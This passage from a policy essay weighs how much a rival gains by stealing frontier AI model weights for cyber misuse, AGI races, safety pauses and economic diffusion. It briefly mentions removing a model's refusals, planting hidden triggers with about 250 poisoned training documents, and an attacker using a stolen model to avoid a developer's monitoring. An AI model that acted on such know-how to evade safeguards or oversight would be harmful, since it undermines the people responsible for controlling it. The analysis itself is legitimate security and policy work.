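Nevo's reasoning about misuse relies on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model makes something newly possible. Suppose breaking into a certain kind of network takes a model that scores 150 on some index. A stolen model with that score can still break in after the leader releases one that scores 160. The thief's advantage lasts until the networks' owners strengthen them, or until the thief could have got an equally capable model without stealing it. Automating AI research may be another such threshold.

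For this kind of use, the stolen model does not lose value steadily, as it does in the simple model of the gain. It keeps all its value until the rival's own models reach the threshold, and then the advantage disappears. If the stolen model scores m points above the threshold, the rival's own models reach the threshold m/g months before they match the stolen model, so the window of use is

L − m/g − d

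months. With the earlier lag of 6.5 months, one month of set-up and progress of 1.2 points a month, a model exactly at the threshold gives the thief 5.5 months. A model 2.4 points above it gives 3.5 months. A thief therefore gains the longest window from a model that has only just become capable of the task.

Real thresholds are less sharp. A model may succeed at a difficult attack once in ten attempts and a weaker one once in 50, so a patient attacker with enough chips can partly make up for a weaker model by trying more often. Defenders can also raise the threshold by using newer models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, so frontier progress does gradually reduce a stolen model's value for hacking.

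### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to release to the public because of the model's skill at attacking software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools.

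An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a program that uses it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that it finds flaws better than other models.

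Other models also find flaws well. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a trial in which the Israeli company A Security planted flaws in purpose-built web applications. Two Chinese open-weight models found 86% and 93% of the flaws per run, matching or beating five commercial American models. Mythos Preview was not in the trial. A thief who stole it would probably gain more from its ability to build exploits than from its ability to find flaws, which the thief could largely do with models it already had.

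### How quickly defenders fix flaws

A fast response to a single flaw takes about two months. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so users have time to install the patch.

The number of flaws is a much bigger problem. According to Anthropic, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched at the time of the April announcement. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, according to its public dashboard, quoted in Openwall (2026). Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

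Progress was still slow nearly five months into the project. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's claim of 26,153 findings with its public ledger, which listed 2,736 of them and marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, a difference Garrity could not reconcile. At the ledger's pace, working through all the findings would take about four years.

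Not every finding is dangerous. Of the findings in the ledger that the software's maintainers also rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, but the maintainers agreed in only 51.3% of cases. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, but his numbers come from Anthropic's records. Anthropic says the count in May was also low because many flaws were still within the usual 90 days for a fix and some maintainers patch without announcing it.

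Companies fix their own code faster than volunteers fix open-source software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

A patch works only once users install it. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that installation is the hard part, because some systems cannot easily restart and patches occasionally crash computers. Meanwhile, an attacker can study the patch to learn where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the time between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap, and think that flaws in this period are in some ways more dangerous than unknown ones.

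A thief with a model that builds exploits well could therefore benefit for a while from the defenders' own repairs. Building exploits this way is already cheap. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a small Chinese open-weight model, public information about two known flaws. The model combined them into an exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a person's attention.

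If a rival had stolen Mythos Preview in April, it would still have had plenty of open-source targets in September, but large companies with their own security teams would have been harder to attack by then.

### Stealing a model to learn what it can do

Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, says outsiders could not try Mythos Preview, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Even without attacking anyone, a government that had the weights could run the model against its own networks, see which defences failed and judge what American agencies might do with it.

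By July, AISI and CAISI had published the results of their tests of Mythos Preview. These results show how capable the model is in general, but a government would need a copy of the model to learn which of its own systems were vulnerable.

A government keeps this knowledge after the model is obsolete, although the details go out of date as it repairs its networks. It also gains less from the theft if it can soon run the same tests with an open-weight model.

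Lohn adds that AI companies are more attractive targets because they hold backlogs of thousands of unfixed software flaws. Such a list might be worth more than the weights to an attacker in a hurry, because it identifies the flaws directly, can be used without chips, and loses value only as maintainers patch the flaws.

Some misuse does not require theft. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's models to run a series of attacks with ordinary hacking tools, trying many approaches until something worked. A stolen copy would mainly have let the attacker avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

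### Biological misuse

Governments also worry that a model could help someone with little training to make a biological weapon. A randomised trial in 2026 tested whether models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work and found no significant benefit. Stolen weights from that generation would probably have been of little help to someone without laboratory skills.

The trial does not show that newer models are equally unhelpful, and its statistically non-significant result does not rule out a small effect. The trial also tested only novices, so a trained biologist might gain more. Developers had expected models to become useful to novices soon. OpenAI wrote of its Deep Research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

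A stolen model that did pass this threshold would probably keep its value longer than one used for hacking. Software companies can distribute a patch in days, but vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting outbreaks take years to build. The thief would still need materials and a laboratory.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide spread. During that period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

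Her argument starts from the falling cost of reproducing a capability. A government can realistically limit who builds the most advanced models, because those models need enormous numbers of chips. But keeping everyone from getting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, gets harder every year.

She compares this with a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Toner would therefore restrict access only temporarily and use the time to prepare, for example by helping power grid and water system operators improve their security. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already urged governments to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, as well as trying to control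 its spread.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability, or researchers can forecast it earlier so that preparation starts sooner. A theft shortens the buffer, but only against the thief and anyone the thief shares the model with. The months lost from the buffer equal the thief's window of use.

The table takes a buffer of five months, which is close to what the Mythos case suggests, and a set-up delay of one month.

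| When the theft happens | When the thief can use the model | Months to prepare against the thief | Share of the buffer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months before the announcement | 2 months before the announcement | 0 | All |
| Day of the announcement | 1 month after | 1 | 80% |
| 3 months after | 4 months after | 4 | 20% |
| 4 months after or later | 5 months after or later | 5 | None |

A theft does the most damage before the model is announced, because outside defenders do not yet know that the capability exists. Keeping the theft secret adds to the damage. AISI treats the time open-weight models take to match frontier models' cyber ability as the time defenders have to prepare. Defenders who planned around that lag would be months late, without knowing it, against a government that had already stolen the model.

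Unless the thief sold or leaked the weights, other attackers would gain nothing, and a hospital preparing for ransomware gangs would still have its full five months.

Toner admits that buffers may be too short, and she is pessimistic about how society would fare if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive at once. The patching figures support her concern, because most of the known open-source flaws remained unpatched after nearly five months of work by a well-funded project.

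### The objection from open-weight models

Open-weight models limit the value of stolen weights for misuse, as they do for other uses. SecureWorld's *Alert* summarises a similar argument by critics of the restrictions on Mythos Preview. They said Zhipu's publication of GLM-5.2 in June showed that restricting the American model would not slow adversaries much.

The argument was premature in June, because GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview on CAISI's Chrome exploit test. It became much more persuasive after Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

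Open-weight models matched Mythos Preview on this test in less than five months. Adding Epoch AI's seven months to AISI's lag of four to seven months would have suggested 11 to 14. Alex Stamos made a closer estimate in April, when he told Platformer (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that open-weight models would catch up in finding flaws in about six months. If set-up took one month, a thief who stole the model on the day it was announced would have had an advantage in this kind of work for less than four months.

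One benchmark cannot show that the two models are equally capable overall. 80,000 Hours still expected China to need some months to produce a model as good as Mythos. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and slightly different test. The newspaper adds that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems in cyber ability.

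The main reply to the objection is that the results of an attack can outlast the advantage that made it possible. Nevo cites the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence. The attackers installed hidden access in 18,000 organisations, chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion, and went unnoticed for about 14 months. A thief with exclusive use of a model for four months could break into networks and stay inside after everyone else had an equally good model. A biological attack would be more obviously irreversible.

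An open release also alerts defenders and gives them the same tool. After a secret theft, only the attacker has the new capability, and the targets have no particular reason to hurry.

The objection also assumes that someone will publish an equally capable model, which may become less likely as models grow more dangerous. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Zhipu delayed the public release of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks for security checks and planned to reserve its most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. The weights came out anyway, and Anthropic's researchers could weaken the model's refusals. If Chinese developers stopped publishing such models, a stolen model would keep its value until the thief's own country caught up.

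How much a thief gains in the meantime also depends on what the thief could already do. Nevo thinks China probably already knows of dozens or hundreds of unpublished software flaws, because its rules require researchers to report any they find to the government. China also has skilled hackers, so a stolen model would mostly let it attack more targets at once. A criminal group would gain abilities it never had, but is much less likely to be able to steal the weights.

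## Why do people who expect AGI soon treat a few months as decisive?

People who expect AGI within a few years think the value of stolen weights depends mostly on when the theft happens. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he granted that the theft of GPT-4's weights would matter little, but argued that companies would need to protect the weights of a future AGI, which he thought they might build in 2027. He wanted them to guard their algorithmic secrets immediately because they were already developing the methods that would lead to AGI.

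### The steps of the argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Within a few years, AI can do most of the work of AI research.
2. AI progress then becomes much faster.
3. A lead of a few months therefore turns into a very large gap in ability.
4. The side with the better AI uses that gap to gain military or economic dominance that lasts.
5. A rival that steals the leader's model just before the acceleration could close most of the gap, and so change who dominates.

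Three of these steps are forecasts: that AI will soon automate its own research, that progress will then accelerate sharply, and that the leader can turn a gap in ability into lasting dominance. Once progress accelerates, it follows mathematically that the gap widens. The conclusion about theft follows if the rival can put the stolen model to work in time.

The forecast of automation has the most evidence behind it, though that evidence is still incomplete. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of safety rules, the forecast would come true if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI caused a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026 and did none of it without human involvement,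 which is well short of replacing the staff.

Anthropic uses "dramatic acceleration" to mean a doubling of the rate of progress, which is harder to reach than it sounds. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency normally each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth in one. Anthropic added in July 2026 that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only kept progress from slowing.

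Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Public test scores do not clearly show this acceleration. Epoch AI dates the last clear speed-up in its index to April 2024, and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggested that progress was not yet accelerating by itself. Amodei can see unreleased models and his own company's research, so he may know something that the scores do not yet reflect.

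The forecast of dominance has the least evidence. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, about a year after AGI. He thought it would speed up all of science and technology, including weapons, and so be "utterly decisive in international military competition". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls a similar claim by Amodei more asserted than demonstrated. He asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why factories, energy, alliances and logistics should suddenly matter so little. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh them, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it.

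The early US monopoly on atomic bombs is an imperfect comparison. It lasted four years, and the United States did not use that time to stop the Soviet project. People who expect superintelligence to be decisive can reply that, unlike atomic bombs, it might disable a rival's weapons or networks without a war. This is hard to test before such an AI exists.

People disagree about how much a few months matter in large part because the probabilities of these forecasts multiply. Someone who gives each of the three an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones come true, should put the chance of all three at about 51%, while someone who gives each a 30% chance should put it below 3%. The first person has good reason to treat a theft as a possible turning point, while the second will mostly see a rival gaining a few months. Even so, a 3% chance might justify expensive security if the outcome were permanent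 domination by a hostile state.

### What the same theft is worth before and during the acceleration

The table shows why the date matters so much by comparing a theft when AI gives researchers modest help with one when it makes the leader's algorithmic research ten times as fast. As in the earlier estimate of research speed-ups, it assumes that a thief with fewer chips gets half the extra speed that the leader gets from the same model. It also holds the speeds fixed for three months and leaves out the set-up delay.

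| | Modest help | Tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's research speed | 1.5 | 10 |
| Rival's speed with its own models | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Rival's speed with the stolen model | 1.25 | 5.5 |
| Rival's gain over three months, in months of unassisted algorithmic progress | 0.15 | 12 |

The later theft is worth 80 times as much, although the rival holds the model for three months in both cases. A one-month set-up delay would cut both gains by a third. In those three months, the leader makes progress that would take 30 months unassisted, while the thief makes 16.5 months' worth. The theft therefore slows the growth of the gap between their laboratories but does not close it.

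Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, thinks a developer needs its strongest security once it reaches the tenfold speed-up. He wants an 80% to 90% chance that even one of China's top three hacking operations of the year would fail to steal the weights within two years. That is roughly SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels. RAND's example of an attack at that level involves about 1,000 leading experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. Soon afterwards, Greenblatt would want the same protection for algorithmic secrets, and against foreign agents using the developer's own computers and model for weapons research.

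He distinguishes two meanings of "tenfold". If algorithms improve ten times as fast, the case for SL5 is strong. If AI only does the work of ten times as many researchers, a shortage of something else, such as chips for experiments, may hold progress back, and full protection may be less urgent, though he would still want it. A commenter with a background in high-security computing replied that nobody could reasonably expect to protect a file in daily use against such an effort for two years, and that he would rather prepare for the consequences of a theft.

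Anthropic thinks developers across the industry will probably need security of about SL4, one level below Greenblatt's recommendation, once AI can automate research. The aim is to prevent even a leading state from causing catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic would set the requirement by the strongest likely thief that is not bound by a credible safety regime, so companies under the same regime would not need to treat one another as threats. Its recommendation may be lower partly because its threshold can be met by a doubling of overall progress.

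### A lead as time for safety

People who expect AGI soon also value a lead because it gives the leader time for safety work. A developer that is six months ahead can pause development for a few months to test a model or correct its behaviour, and still be ahead when it resumes. If a rival steals the model, the developer has to cut the pause short or risk falling behind.

Anthropic's commitment to pause depends partly on such a lead. If it develops a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. If careless competitors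 are close behind, it says it would strongly consider pausing but does not firmly promise to.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to making its models safe enough whatever others did. Anthropic now argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. He accepted that the company had given the impression that it was bound to pause on its own.

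The policy does not cover what happens to the promise if someone steals the model. By its logic, a theft that Anthropic knew about could end both the lead and the duty to delay. An unnoticed theft would be worse, because Anthropic might go on pausing while the thief did research. With the speeds in the table's right-hand column and one month of set-up, a rival would make 12.5 months of unassisted algorithmic progress during a three-month pause. That would be enough to close a 6.5-month lag if the leader had been working at 1.5 times its unassisted pace, but not if it had been working at three times that pace. The lag would equal about ten months of unassisted research in the first case and about 20 in the second.

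How much a lead can improve safety depends on how long the safety work takes. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. But he acknowledges, as Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down*, that democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead allows. A lead of six to nine months would provide between a quarter and three quarters of the year or two he wants. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or an agreement with China.

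In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposed laws that would, among other things, limit how fast AI improves itself. If every leading developer kept to such limits, a lead of a few months would stay closer to a few months of ordinary progress, and a theft would be worth less. But a thief not bound by the limits could use a stolen model to advance faster than its victim was allowed to.

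Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, thinks a year or two is far too little time to make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that this would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing. In that case, the length of the lead would again determine how slowly a careful developer could go. So even someone who expects AGI soon can think that a few months are not enough to make it safe, with or without a theft.

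Slowing down may shrink the American lead less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy, because they distil American models, copy proven methods and train on similar data. Without that help, the article estimates, they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the true gap might hardly change. Limiting computing power would shrink the lead more. By the earlier formula, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by one halving time, or about three months of the 13-month lead that chips alone would give.

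Theft would undo some of this protection, because a thief can take a model that its developer is holding back.

### "Every month counts"

Some people value a lead of months without expecting AGI soon. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued against "an FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He said the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

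Sacks's argument assumes only that a technological lead is worth having in trade and defence, not that AI progress is about to accelerate. In the same interview he called the alarm about AI close to a "moral panic" and saw very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe, although he described Anthropic's Mythos model as at the level of a cyber weapon. On that view each month is worth about the same, between 11% and 17% of the lead he describes, and a theft would be a serious but ordinary loss. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, gives little weight to months in 2024 and a great deal to months just before AGI.

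Sacks wants to protect a short lead from regulation, while Amodei wants to use some of it to work on safety. 80,000 Hours questions how consistently Sacks has tried to protect the lead, since as an adviser he pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's chip sales abroad, and chips are one of the things China lacks. It also reports that he held stakes in hundreds of AI-related companies at the time. Sacks says ethics officials approved his position.

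### A thief with fewer chips

If computing power decides who wins, stolen weights may not matter much. In an essay on two possible futures for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic calls computing power "the most important ingredient" for developing frontier models and says democracies hold a substantial lead in it.

Greenblatt largely agrees about chips, because he expects the thefts to happen anyway. In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he predicts how well American companies will protect three successive kinds of AI if it arrives soon:

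| Kind of AI | Security he expects | Outcome he expects |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up AI research labour tenfold | SL3 or lower | Easy to steal, if a rival wants it |
| Outperforms the top human experts | SL4 or lower | A rival probably steals it |
| Far beyond human ability | Better, partly thanks to AI's own work on security | Probably stays secure |

Both countries would then have AI that could replace human experts. The differences between them would come mainly from their chips, how long they took to adapt to a stolen model and how well they used it. He considers chips the most important, partly because the AI itself could shorten the other delays, so he wants export controls to cover chips suited to running models as well as those suited to training them. He adds that if China were ahead and kept its models secret, the United States would steal them.

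A shortage of chips makes it unlikely that a thief would overtake a leader who keeps working at full speed. In the calculation above, the research gap still grows by 13.5 months of unassisted progress in three months, compared with 25.5 without the theft. But the thief might not need to win. A model good enough to protect its networks and weapons could be enough to keep the leader from dominating it, and knowing that a rival had such a model would make any pause harder to justify. A chip shortage therefore weakens the claim that a theft would let the thief win more than it weakens the claim that a theft could deprive the leader of a decisive advantage.

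### Sabotage and deterrence

Rivals might also stop a leader from using its advantage. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. States can already attack one another's AI projects, for example by hacking them. A state that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would threaten to sabotage the rival's project. Since both sides could do this, neither would dare to race for a monopoly on superintelligence. The three say this situation may soon exist and deny that they are calling for attacks.

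If such deterrence worked, a lead of a few months could not become lasting dominance, and stealing the leader's model would matter less. However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would probably slow progress only temporarily and would risk military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the only remaining deterrent would be the threat of a missile strike, which would be dangerously unstable.

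That conflicts with protecting the weights. Some measures that keep spies out of a data centre would also keep saboteurs out, so a developer that achieved the security Greenblatt wants could weaken the deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on. A rival that could no longer steal the model or quietly disrupt the project would have fewer options short of force.

Sabotage may also make a lead of months more fragile. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force working towards SL5, describes a "snowball point" at which AI does much of the critical work of AI research. She says a leader sabotaged at that point "may have permanently lost", because nobody knows whether it would have days, weeks or months to recover. A rival that combined theft with sabotage would gain the most, because it could work with the stolen model while the leader could not progress.

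### A rival that is catching up anyway

The closer a rival is to the frontier, the less it gains by stealing. Greenblatt, who wrote his post after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, concedes that a more competitive Chinese industry makes security "somewhat less appealing" and politically harder to support. Chinese developers would also need less time to adapt to whatever they stole.

On the numbers above, three months with the stolen model would gain the rival 12 months of unassisted progress if its own models sped up its research 1.5 times, but 4.5 months if they sped it up fourfold. A country that had caught up would gain almost nothing.

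Greenblatt still thinks that better security is worthwhile, and that it is very important to have strong security before superintelligence arrives. DeepSeek's success changed his view of the race only a little, because he had already assumed that China would steal American models and methods if AGI came soon. He therefore expected the two countries to be roughly equal in everything but chips and the skill to use them. If strong security prevented the thefts, the strength of China's own developers would matter much more.

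Thiergart gives two other reasons to protect the weights even if China catches up. Evenly matched countries have a greater incentive to sabotage each other, and weak defences would expose a developer to sabotage as well as theft. Other states with strong hackers would still want to attack the leading models.

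## Why do gradualists see a brief gain that fades?

Gradualists think that a country gains wealth and power from AI by using it throughout its economy and armed forces, which takes years. Developers replace their best models within months, so newer models overtake a stolen one before many companies, ministries or military units have learned to use it.

This argument assumes only that people and organisations take up new tools slowly, not that AI research progresses slowly. A gradualist can accept that test scores are rising fast and still doubt that a few months with a better model would change much.

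### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed societies profoundly but gradually. They distinguish inventing methods such as language models from building products with them, and both from diffusion, the spread of those products through society. They care most about the speed of diffusion because they expect most benefits and harms to come from use.

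Electricity is one of their main examples. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar delay in AI. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

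Diffusion is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each trial on public roads had to be safe before a larger one could follow.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), a follow-up essay in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts, and that a company's claim to have built AGI would have no consequences for businesses or policymakers. If they are right, a theft just before AGI would be no more decisive than a theft at any other time, contrary to Aschenbrenner's view.

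They also reject basing AI policy on probabilities, such as by multiplying the chances of automation, acceleration and dominance. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past ones, but AI catastrophes have no such record and no precise model. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology, since steady early growth is consistent with a sudden change later. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out that AI could greatly speed up its own development, but they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely, and that the resulting models would still take years to spread.

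### How much of the gain arrives in time?

The simple model of a theft assumes that the rival uses the stolen model at full scale as soon as set-up ends. To add diffusion, suppose that use starts at zero and grows steadily until it is complete after T months. The window of use, w, is still the lag minus the set-up delay. Because the model's advantage shrinks while its use grows, the rival collects only this share of the full gain:

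w / (3T)

The formula holds when diffusion takes at least as long as the window. The table applies it to the earlier 5.5-month window, using illustrative diffusion times.

| Who uses the stolen model | Time to full use | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| A whole economy | 20 years | 0.8% |
| A whole economy, spreading fast | 10 years | 1.5% |
| Armed forces | 3 years | 5% |
| One company | 6 months | 31% |
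| A small team that is ready to start | None | 100% |

On these assumptions, a national economy would gain almost nothing from a stolen model before the country's own models caught up, while a small team could get the model's full benefit. Much of the disagreement about stolen weights is therefore about who would use them.

The shares for whole economies are probably too low for a country that already uses AI widely, because a firm that has built its work around one model can switch to a better one much faster than it adopted the first. But a thief would need enough chips to serve all those firms, and it could hardly offer them the stolen model without revealing the theft.

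### Diffusion and great powers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about the rise and fall of great powers. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries rose through their ability to spread general-purpose technologies, which have uses in nearly every industry. Other scholars have tended to credit innovating first in leading industries, such as chemicals or electricity. In an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding said the leaders of past industrial revolutions did not necessarily monopolise the newest inventions, but they adopted them across their whole economies, helped by institutions that trained large numbers of people to use them.

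Analysts disagree about which country is better at diffusion. In *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a conversation published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, Ding says the United States is better placed because more of its training institutions meet a basic standard of quality. He advises Washington to concentrate on "running fast" instead of restricting China's access to advanced technology. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), the security company Recorded Future also considers it "very likely" that diffusion, more than innovation, will decide who benefits from AI, but finds it unclear which country is ahead. China leads in AI patents in many industries, but a patent shows that someone has invented a use for AI, not that firms have adopted it.

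If Ding is right, a rival that steals weights gains the less important part of what it needs to compete. It would still need usable data, engineers who can apply the model and managers who will reorganise work around it. Recorded Future nevertheless expects China to continue its economic espionage and advises Western AI companies to protect themselves from theft.

The argument is much less developed for armed forces. Ding (2023) testified to the Senate intelligence committee that his analysis was especially relevant to economic competition and less relevant to other ways AI could affect national security. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis.

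Two essays from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, extend the argument to war. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would bring military advantages, but that the benefit of having it first is easy to overstate, because armies adapt quickly to what their enemies do and AGI on the battlefield would face many of the obstacles that make decisive victories between great powers rare. *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI could cause strategic surprise only if a military had integrated it into its capabilities. Nobody has fought a war with AGI, so both essays reason from other wars and technologies. Their arguments also apply more to armies than to hackers and intelligence analysts, who can use a new model without new equipment or doctrine.

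### Two different races

Andrew Lohn's April 2026 testimony gives another reason to think that China has had limited use for stolen weights. He believes that the two countries have different goals. American companies want the most capable systems regardless of cost, and hope to build an AGI that improves itself and gives them a runaway advantage. Chinese companies want their models to be widely used, so they give away ones that are good enough for many purposes and cheaper to develop.

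Wide use of a model also brings strategic gains. Lohn says free Chinese models undercut American AI services and reduce the influence the United States would have as the world's supplier. American developers used to lead in open models as well, but no longer do. Even major US companies use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet.

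Lohn warns Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on the frontier. Beijing's firewall blocks American AI services, on top of the companies' own restrictions. Lohn writes that China had not bought any of the AI chips Washington had recently allowed it to buy, apparently because Beijing would accept shortages to build up its own industry. Beijing may also fear foreign models that a supplier could cut off in a crisis or that contain hidden triggers. He cites research showing that 250 documents in a model's training data are enough to plant such a trigger. A developer cannot cut off a stolen copy, but the fear of triggers would still apply.

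A theft could still help a country that wants its models widely used. Publishing the stolen weights would expose the thief, but a Chinese developer could train its own open-weight model on the stolen model's answers and give that away. Because the developer would be running the stolen model itself, no American company could limit how many questions it asked or close its accounts.

Lohn thinks China has growing motives to steal model weights, because the leading models have begun to give a practical advantage in cybersecurity. In 2025 the American company XBow, which uses AI to look for software flaws, topped a leaderboard that ranks people and companies by the flaws they report. Another motive is to test unreleased models such as Mythos Preview. Theft could also strengthen Chinese industry and weaken American markets and influence.

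He also sees less restraint than a decade ago, when talks between Presidents Obama and Xi raised hopes that China would stop hacking for commercial gain. Still, he calls China's incentives "mixed" and regards the risk that AI will greatly increase its hacking as more hypothetical than realised so far.

Lohn makes one point that weakens the diffusion argument. New technology spreads slowly in part because much of the know-how is in people's heads. A thief with the designs for the most advanced chip-making machines would still lack the engineers' decades of experience in keeping them running. Companies are now recording such knowledge in digital form so that AI agents can use it, and spies can copy those records. A rival might then steal some of the know-how along with the technology.

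### What stolen weights add to free ones

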